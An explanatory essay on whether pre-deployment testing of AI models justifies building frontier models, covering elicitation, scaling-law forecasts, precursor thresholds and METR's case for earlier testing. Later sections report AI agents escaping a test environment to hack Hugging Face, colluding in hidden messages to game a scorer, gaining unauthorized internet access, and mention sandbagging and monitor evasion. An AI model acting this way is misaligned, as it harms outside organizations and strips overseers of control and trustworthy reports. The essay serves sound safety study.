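# Does pre-deployment testing of AI models justify building them?

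## What is pre-deployment testing, and why is it said to need the newest models?

Pre-deployment testing is the examination of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model before its public release. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks. They also look for harmful behaviour and for weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the practice with crash tests for cars and choking-hazard tests for toys.

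Testing also bears on whether companies should build ever more capable models. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has argued since 2023 that safety research needs the most advanced systems. Pre-deployment testing is the strongest example for this argument, because checking whether a newly trained model is dangerous seems to require that very model. Much other safety research can be done on older, smaller or openly released models.

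### Models, developers and testers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text and images. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, so a model can lose the label when more capable ones appear. The developer is the company that trains the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training away its refusals. Many developers of frontier models therefore keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers save the weights periodically during training, and each saved version is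 called a checkpoint. Testers work on a checkpoint, which may differ from the version later released to the public.

The developer usually tests a model first. Third-party evaluators, which are organizations outside both the developer and the government, may also test it or review the developer's own risk assessments. Examples include METR, a non-profit, and SecureBio, which focuses on biology. These evaluators bring specialized knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

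Some governments have testing bodies of their own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records. The American counterpart also dates from 2023, when it was the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It has since changed its name again. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. (NIST is the US standards institute that houses the centre.)

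### A test from start to finish

Designing a test starts with identifying a threat. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute worked in its first year. Its staff trace a path from one of the model's abilities to a harm in the world, for example from skill at writing code to an attack on critical infrastructure. They call this risk modelling, and it determines much of the test's design. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the prompts should resemble those of an inexperienced person.

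Next, testers write the tasks. Trying out large-scale harm directly would be dangerous, so they use stand-ins and have to check that each one measures the ability in question. For cyberattacks, UK AISI uses many capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. A program can score these. For chemistry and biology, testers can use question sets with grading rules from experts. They can also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmless version of the task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

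Good test tasks are becoming expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that such flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

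The testers then run a checkpoint on the tasks. A model on its own only returns an output, so they add software, known as scaffolding, that lets it use tools, receive the results and recover from errors. With scaffolding, the model becomes an agent that can work through a task with many steps.

A first run rarely shows the most that a model can do, so testers try to draw out more of its ability, which is called elicitation. They rewrite the prompts, adjust settings, improve the scaffolding, get around the safeguards, or give the model extra training on similar tasks. Without this effort, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Testers who tune a model on the same tasks that they later score will overrate it, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. The institute concedes that it has a long way to go before it can claim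 to reach what a determined attacker could get. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies generally do not test versions with special training in one dangerous skill, and so underestimate what their models could do. Only OpenAI has committed to such tests, and there is limited evidence that it carries them out.

A score means little without a comparison, so UK AISI runs the same tasks on other models and on human experts or novices, depending on the threat. It says it aims to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a capability threshold, a level of ability that signals severe risk and should trigger some action. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If the results are worrying, UK AISI spends one or two weeks looking more closely and then, if necessary, several weeks working with outside experts or human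 subjects.

The last step is the decision about release, and OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is a recent example. OpenAI already had a policy for such decisions, the Preparedness Framework. It first published the framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too, even if it does not plan to release the model.

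In early August OpenAI announced that, after internal evaluations, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It expanded testing and slowed development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the model at the Critical level. This means that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can work without step-by-step human direction to find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise attacks on them. OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and the company kept the most powerful cyber functions for a restricted group, according to Axios'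 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The Critical finding therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI itself had written the rule, run the first tests and made the decision.

Testers use the phrase "cannot rule out" because a test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure shows only that the model didn't complete it under the elicitation methods they used. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

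### Capability, propensity and safeguards

The Astra decision depended mainly on capability, which is what a model can do when someone pushes it. Testers also study propensity, which is what a model tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving a user or going beyond the task. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software the victim relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A model can be capable of such an attack but never carry one out unasked, so a capability score cannot replace a propensity test.

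Propensity can also vary a great deal between models of similar strength. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, several models worked on the same challenge, and in a minority of runs an agent took harmful action against real people or organizations on the live internet. The institute found that almost all of these actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Differences in how often each model ran might account for part of the gap, but a tester who had studied only the other models would have had little warning of this behavior.

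Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing the abilities a model has: training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious use. Testers attack these safeguards as a misuser would. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how UK AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 using cyber benchmarks, simulated attacks and an assessment of safeguards. DigitalToday reported that a red team, testers who play the attacker, needed about six hours to find a way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem prevented a final check that it worked.

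Strong safeguards can hide a model's capabilities from a tester, because a model that refuses a task may look the same as one that can't do it. This is one reason developers frequently give CAISI, the American centre, versions with reduced or removed safeguards, a practice CAISI described in May 2026.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

The best-known statement that safety work needs frontier models is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic says there that a major reason for its existence is the belief that safety research on frontier systems is necessary. The argument starts from empiricism: progress in science and engineering is hard without close contact with the thing under study. Anthropic admits that this alone would not require large models, since smaller ones might serve. It thinks they do not, because large models differ in kind from small ones and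 change in sudden, unpredictable ways as they grow. It then gives four reasons:

1. Many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and are hard or impossible to work on without such systems.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Its examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles, and debate, in which models argue against each other to help a judge.
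3. The concern is with future models, so researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change with scale.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence of it, and Anthropic expects that only large models can supply that evidence.

These arguments appeal to research in general, and none is about pre-deployment testing. The fourth comes close, but it concerns making a case to the world about large models as a class, whereas a pre-deployment test informs a decision about one model. Elsewhere in the post, Anthropic did mention a plan to let an independent outside organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

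The reasons also differ in how much they require the newest models. The first two require a certain level of capability, and a level that only the newest models reach one year may be common among older models a few years later. The third requires a series of models of different sizes, with the newest at one end. Only the fourth requires the most capable current model, because evidence about last year's model doesn't establish what this year's can do.

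Anthropic acknowledged that research with a safety motive might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it wrote that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier. In a footnote, it added that API access is not enough, because it believed it had to develop AI systems itself to do interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

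### The argument from testing

Other parts of the same post show that much safety work can be done without the newest model. Anthropic reports that its interpretability researchers, working with small language models, found a mechanism behind much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. To study deception and similar failures, it planned to deliberately train those traits into models too weak to be dangerous. Theoretical work may need no model at all. Much of test design can also be done on existing models. UK AISI, for example, develops its baselines by running its test suites on publicly available systems.

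A finding about a new model is another matter. Researchers can write a capture-the-flag challenge and calibrate it on older systems, but the score that OpenAI needed in August 2026 was Astra's. This makes testing a firmer basis for the claim about the frontier than research in general, and one can reconstruct the resulting argument in four steps:

1. Whether a new model is dangerous is a fact about that model.
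2. Finding out takes access to it.
3. Only its builder has secure access.
4. So safety-focused organizations should build frontier models.

The unpredictable changes that Anthropic describes and the spread of behaviour in UK AISI's cyber test both support the first step. Danger also depends on things outside the model, including what people use it for and who gets access to it, as Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce told NPR. A tester therefore has to know about these things as well as the model itself.

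The second step is plausible for the same reasons, but it assumes that no forecast based on earlier models could replace a test.

The third step depends on the word "secure". Each extra copy of the weights could be stolen, and developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access. Bucknall and Trager, in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, accept that closed release makes it hard to give outsiders enough access for important safety research. They treat this as a problem that better arrangements could ease, and suggest an API that would give each researcher the minimum access their work requires. Taken literally, the third step is false, because CAISI, the American centre, reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that the builder has access by default and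 everyone else needs its permission, which it can limit or withdraw.

Only the fourth step is about what anyone should do, and it does not follow from the first three alone. It also requires the premises that frontier models will exist whether or not safety-focused organizations build them, and that testers cannot get adequate access any other way.

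## Does judging a new model's danger require the model itself?

The argument from testing begins by claiming that a new model's danger is a fact about that model, and that finding out how dangerous it is requires access to it. The second claim doesn't distinguish making a test from running it, and only running it requires the new model. It also leaves out other evidence, such as the trend across earlier models, from which people who cannot run the test might be able to judge the danger.

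### Making the test

Much of the work of judging a model's danger can be done before the model exists, as a chemistry benchmark called DualChem shows. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing tools for businesses and governments, developed it with CAISSI, the American centre, and published it in October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, including how to design, synthesize and purify molecules. A student might ask any of them, but the answers could also help someone who means harm. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them, and government specialists advised on what the questions should cover.

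Scale ran more than 30 models on the benchmark. On average they answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help. The models often identified a question as potentially harmful but usually answered it anyway. Their ratings of the risk's severity agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. She found no such pattern, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

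A gain of 16 percentage points is substantial, but it does not establish that any of these models is dangerous. The participants already knew some chemistry, and answering questions about laboratory steps falls far short of making a weapon. Someone still has to work out how the score relates to actual harm. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government should do this analysis and make any policy decision that follows.

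Writing the 600 questions did not require a future model. About 20 months passed between Scale's agreement with CAISSI and DualChem's publication, while UK AISI's closest examinations of a new model take several weeks, so the writing has to start well before the model arrives. Scale also keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to widely shared tests, so CAISSI could use them on a model that nobody has trained yet.

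Newer models help show when a benchmark needs harder questions, because it can't distinguish among the strongest models once they answer nearly every question correctly. But anyone who can use released models can see that scores are nearing the maximum, so this is no reason for the benchmark's makers to train a frontier model themselves.

However, a tester who wants the next model's score on DualChem needs either the model or a way to estimate the score without it. The main ways to estimate it are extrapolating from trends, testing earlier or smaller versions, and comparing the model with those already released.

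### Extrapolating from trends

Developers can already predict a new model's loss fairly well. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as the developer uses more computing power for training. Developers fit the curve to small models and extend it to larger ones.

Loss is not the same as an ability to carry out a cyberattack, so a forecaster also has to predict scores on tasks. A score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which means that the curve has to flatten at both ends. Researchers therefore often use an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. For models from a single family, such as the small, medium and large versions of Meta's Llama 2, the form is

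E ≈ σ(β log C + α), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here E is the share of tasks the model fails, and C is the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The forecaster chooses α and β to fit the family. If more computation reduces failures, β is negative.

The difficulty is that a family usually contains only three to five models, and each family has its own α and β. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to combine families. They call the result an observational scaling law, because it uses models that other people have already trained. The method has four steps:

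1. Collect scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Ruan and colleagues did this for 77 models from 21 families.
2. Look for a few combinations of these scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Together the three give each model a short list of numbers, S.
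3. Fit a sigmoid that links S to the harder task of interest: E ≈ h σ(β·S + α). The extra number h adjusts the height of the curve.
4. Link S to computation within each family: S ≈ θ log C + ν. The values of θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability than others from the same computation.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because large models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When only five models cover a huge range of sizes, a steep S-shaped curve looks like a jump. With dozens of models, Ruan and colleagues found smooth curves for the four tasks they examined most closely, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to weaker models, some of which did barely better than chance, and predicted where stronger ones would begin to succeed. They also used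 results from clearly weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

In May 2024 they published their fitted curves, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards, and promised to check them against later models. By September they had checked 20, including Llama 3.1 405B, the largest in its series. They report that the predictions held up on the four tasks.

This is encouraging for forecasters, but less so for anyone hoping to judge a model without access to it. Each new model's S came from its own benchmark scores. The researchers predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests, so somebody had to run GPT-4. A tester could use the method to replace an expensive or hazardous test with a cheap and harmless one, but would still need the model. A forecast for a model that doesn't exist has to use the fourth step, which estimates S from computation.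 That forecast depends on θ and ν staying the same, and a developer that changes its training recipe may change both.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, address a question closer to the forecaster's. Given only the computation spent on a model's initial training, how well could it score after the further training that developers usually add? They estimate a line that 98% of models should fall below. This suits an assessment of danger better than an average would, since the worry is how much someone could get out of a model. Their curve is

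q(z) = y₀ + L σ(a + βz),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of training computation, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve and y₀ + L is the highest. In this version β is zero or positive, because q is a score rather than a failure rate.

They fitted the curve to open models from one period and checked it on those released in the next, between mid-2024 and March 2025. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The size of the misses also remained stable. On difficult mathematics problems, more new models than intended scored above the curve, because developers were getting better performance from the same amount of computation. The same happened to a smaller degree on an instruction-following benchmark.

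Knowing the computation improved the predictions, though not overwhelmingly. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid's calibration error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. Zhang and colleagues made these checks only within the range of computation that the earlier models had covered, so they tested whether the trend lasted over time but not whether it extends to models larger than any in the data. They also note that a new architecture or training recipe could push the line upward.

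*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that ordinary sigmoid forecasts of models' scores on 66 tasks missed by 3.56 percentage points on average, while a neural network trained to make the forecasts missed by 1.99. But the network uses a model's earlier scores and its losses during training, so it needs data from the training run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks models get worse as they grow, and on others they get worse before they improve.

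These results are compatible because a forecaster can be close on average over many tasks and still be badly wrong about a few. A low average error is of little use if the dangerous ability is among those few.

Some researchers try to get around the irregularity by predicting task scores from loss instead of computation. *Small-Scale Experiments* supports this approach, stating that models which predict text equally well have the same abilities, even where those abilities are hard to know in advance. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with almost identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Even if equal loss does mean equal abilities, the approach helps least at the frontier. A developer can predict that its next model will reach a lower loss than any before it, but it has no earlier model at that loss to show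 which abilities to expect.

All of these checks used ordinary benchmarks. Dangerous capabilities are probably harder to forecast, because there is less data to fit a curve to. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, most methods require either one family of models at several sizes or informative scores from a wide range of models. Tests of dangerous capabilities are expensive and often secret, and most older models may score close to zero on the hardest tasks.

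### Testing earlier or smaller versions

A tester can also use a closer stand-in for the new model, either a smaller version of it or a checkpoint from partway through training. The developer sets a warning threshold below the level of ability it considers dangerous. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin, which has to cover any ability the model gains between the test and its final form.

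*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind this practice and the assumptions it depends on. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the same procedure in the safety plans of the large developers. The developer first considers how future models could cause harm. It then identifies precursors, abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and writes tasks to detect them. If a model shows a precursor, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions.

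The procedure depends on an assumption that the plans leave implicit: the precursor must appear long enough before the full ability for evaluators to notice it and stop. Barnett and Thiergart express this as a gap in time and computation. In the simplest case the precursor is a lower score on the same tasks, and the sigmoid shows how large the gap is. If a model solves a share σ(a + βz) of the tasks, then going from a score of p to a higher score of q takes an increase in z of

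[ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] / β.

Suppose the alarm is at 10% and the danger threshold at 40%. The part in square brackets is then about 1.79. Training computation has to grow about fourfold to get from the alarm to the danger threshold if β is 3, but only by about 50% if β is 10. A developer that tests after every doubling of computation would get at least one warning in the first case. In the second, one test could come in below the alarm level and the next could find a dangerous model.

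The developer has to estimate β from existing results, and when every checkpoint scores near zero, a gentle slope and a steep one fit those results about equally well. Ruan and colleagues succeeded with models that scored barely above chance, which suggests that a useful estimate is sometimes possible. But they had dozens of models, and their four tasks had answers that are easy to check.

Tests may not detect a precursor before the dangerous ability appears, and Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways this can happen. The precursor and the dangerous ability may have a common cause and arrive together. Ability may jump sharply, or a model may go from having few of the precursors to having all of them after a small increase in scale. The precursor may come first, but by less than the interval between tests. And a supposed precursor may be unnecessary, in which case a model could acquire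 the dangerous ability without it. Some orderings do look safe. For example, a model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart object that no method exists for showing in general that precursors come first, or for predicting how large the gap will be.

Further training after the checkpoint causes another error, and its size depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of models that had received only their initial training with the best scores that models reached after further training. The scores were close on tests of knowledge, but the models without further training scored far lower on mathematics and following instructions. An early checkpoint may therefore be a fair guide to what the final model will know about pathogens, but a poor guide to how well it will reason through a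 long task. A single safety margin for all dangerous capabilities would be too wide for some and too narrow for others.

*Declare and Justify* lists three assumptions behind a test of an existing model: that the testers have considered all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Judgements about future models need versions of these three and four more, which are that the precursors are necessary, that the gap is large enough, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. A forecaster who fits a curve to scores from poor elicitation will get a forecast that is too low, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

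Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify all these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also noted that forecasters had no track record to justify confidence. The checks by Ruan and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues have since begun to build one, but only for ordinary abilities and mostly for openly released models.

### Comparing with released models

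If a released model resembles the new one, its test results can be used to estimate the new model's danger. The two models might have used similar amounts of training computation, scored similarly on ordinary benchmarks, or been built from the same base model. This substitute requires the fewest resources, and it works as long as similar models behave similarly.

An earlier model's score can be a poor estimate of a later model's. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* gives the scores of several models on 99 problems from drug research. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0%, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%. Someone who used GPT-6 Astra's score to estimate GPT-6.2 Astra's would have been off by about one point, which could be chance on 99 problems, but someone who used GPT-5.6 Sol's score to estimate GPT-6.1 Sol's would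 have been off by almost 24. Neither could have known from the earlier score how large the error would be. These are tests of useful science, though, and dangerous capabilities might develop differently.

Resemblance in ability also says little about propensity, as the harmful actions of Mythos 5 in UK AISI's cyber test showed.

A different kind of comparison estimates how much a new model adds to existing risk. For biological weapons, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model called Beam with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and concludes that Beam's additional contribution is immaterial. This argument has some force, because a person Beam refused to help could turn to the open model, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

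The comparison still required testing Beam. The report's evidence comes from tests of Beam's knowledge, its work as an agent and its refusals, a trial in which people used it, and an outside evaluation. The comparison changed the standard Beam had to meet from a fixed level of danger to the level of a model already in circulation. If that open model already gives serious help with weapons, an equally capable model is dangerous too. Developers could also release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and every developer could truthfully report that it had added almost no danger.

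The report's chemistry results show why testers need to check whether a new model is similar to existing ones. The models it covers scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on a 408-question multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 25%. A tester has to know where the new model falls in such a range before calling it comparable to any of the others. If the new model is more capable than every model released so far, none of them is comparable.

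### A forecast and a test of the same model

A direct test can help settle what a forecast leaves uncertain. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve at least 40% of a certain type of hacking task. Forecasters use earlier models' results to predict that the new one will solve 30%, with a plausible range of 15 to 50%. Their best estimate is below the threshold, but the range extends well above it, so the developer can't use the forecast alone to rule out that the model is dangerous.

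Now suppose that testers get access, run the model on 100 such tasks, and find that it solves 30. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share solved and n the number of tasks. With p = 0.3 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 21 to 39%. All of it lies below 40%, so the test can clear the model, although the forecast had the same central estimate.

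The margin is thin, since solving 31 tasks would have put the upper end of the interval slightly over 40%. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by adding tasks. With 400 tasks, the same 30% would give an interval of about 25.5% to 34.5%. Forecasters have no equally simple remedy, because much of their uncertainty is about how the curve continues beyond the models they have seen, and measuring old models more precisely does little to settle that.

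The interval covers only the chance in which tasks the testers chose. It doesn't account for incomplete elicitation, or for the model having detected the test and underperformed in response. If the model could have solved another 12 tasks with better tools, its real success rate is 42%, and the testers' narrow interval is centered on the wrong number. A forecast fitted to poorly elicited scores has the same weakness.

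In other cases the forecast would have been enough. If the range were 2 to 10%, a developer could reasonably skip the direct test or run a brief one as a check. If it were 60 to 85%, the developer could treat the model as dangerous straight away. A direct test matters most when the plausible range includes the threshold, which is likely for frontier models because they are the first to approach each new level of danger.

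The developer can also assume, without further testing, that the model is over the threshold and apply the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI did something like this when it slowed work on Astra before it had placed the model at the Critical level. This approach may restrict a harmless model unnecessarily. A developer can therefore restrain a model on weak evidence, but it needs strong evidence, and usually a direct test, to show that a model near the threshold is safe to release without those safeguards.

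The first step of the argument still holds, because danger is a fact about a particular model and its circumstances, even if other models provide evidence about it. The second step is too strong. A direct test requires the model by definition, but a judgement of danger can be based on a forecast, a precursor or a comparison, which will sometimes be enough. A more defensible version is that when such evidence leaves a model's danger in doubt, only a test of that model can show that it is below the threshold.

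### Deciding whether to train the model

A test of a finished model comes too late to inform the decision whether to train it. Barnett and Thiergart report that developers accept that some systems may be unsafe even to create. Someone could steal a poorly protected model, or a model could break out of the computer systems meant to contain it. METR calls for earlier testing because it, too, is concerned about harm before release. Tests of checkpoints can help a developer decide whether to continue a training run, but before the run begins the developer has only forecasts, including those based on tests of its previous models.

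In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that predicting the abilities of the company's next model was "a fun guessing game" until the company trained it (quoted by Barnett and Thiergart). Forecasting methods have improved since then, but forecasting is hardest when a company is deciding whether to train a model. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only on new models whose training computation lay within the range of earlier ones, while a company planning the largest training run so far needs a forecast beyond that range.

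## Is a test just before release early enough?

Testing just before release makes sense for most products because the danger to the public begins when customers receive them. In January 2025 METR argued that powerful AI models are different, because a company can endanger the public by using a model internally, or merely by having it. The criticism also applied to METR's own past evaluations, which had concentrated on the period before release, as had UK AISI's work and the safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

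### Dangers before release

A test shortly before release does little to prevent one danger, theft of the model's weights. METR points out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can take a model off its API or tell staff to stop using it, but the weights remain, and without strong security a thief can steal them even if the company never trains the model further.

Employees could also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. METR adds that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. If staff have already used a model for months, a test just before release comes too late to prevent either.

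The model itself could also cause harm. An agent working inside the company might pursue a goal nobody gave it. It could sabotage AI research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. This could happen even during training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and if those tasks involve running code, the model is already acting on real computers. METR gave no examples of such behaviour in 2025, but there were some in summer 2026.

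METR recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do and avoid building one that their precautions can't handle. It wants them to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wants them to secure model weights before developing stronger models, and to monitor for misuse by employees and misbehaviour by AI agents. Developers should disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies for deciding when to scale up, METR says, though they may keep some details private for security. It also calls for much stronger whistleblower protection to assure the public that companies follow those policies.

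METR says in footnotes that pre-deployment testing is probably necessary for responsible development and can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using an API for cybercrime. But it objects to treating a model as completely safe until release. Of its proposed remedies, only earlier tests and monitoring require access to the new model.

### Assessing companies on a regular schedule

In 2026 METR piloted an assessment that did not depend on release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to the most capable models they had internally between 16 February and 16 March, including the models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast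 progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after each company had decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

METR organized the evidence around means, motive and opportunity. To study means, it ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. For motive, it collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or gone beyond what a user wanted, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. For opportunity, it examined the companies' monitoring, and one METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to see whether an agent could evade the monitors there. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept it going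 against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected such operations to become harder to stop in the following months.

The report assessed companies rather than individual models. This suits the danger from internal agents, which depends on what the company lets them do and how closely it watches them, as well as on the model. A release test might also miss a model that the company uses internally but never sells. For risks from misaligned agents, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodically assessing a company much more promising than assessing a single model at its release.

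The companies kept considerable control over the pilot. Before approving the use of its non-public information, any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. The companies could also remove or anonymize that information, and METR explicitly mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits its need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgement calls. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on some of its earlier agreements.

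A regular schedule also leaves gaps. The most serious testing incident of 2026 lasted from May to July, between METR's first assessment and its next, which was tentatively planned for late that year.

### Tests that caused harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It wanted to measure the most they could do, so it ran them without the safeguards it applies to public versions. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July, after Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

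OpenAI later invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. They spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. These agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve.

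The trouble began well before the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves an unauthorized message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI did not intend it to have |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes cyber tests |
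| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule requiring testing before release would not have applied to it. Even if OpenAI had planned to release it, a final test would have come after the first signs of trouble. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July security incident did not understand its significance.

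The test itself made the behaviour more likely. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR says that the agents who began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, which the test's creators had included by mistake. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A test of maximum capability can therefore be more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model.

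Better precautions could have reduced that danger. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored chains of thought in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing.

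OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, dates the earliest incident to April. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

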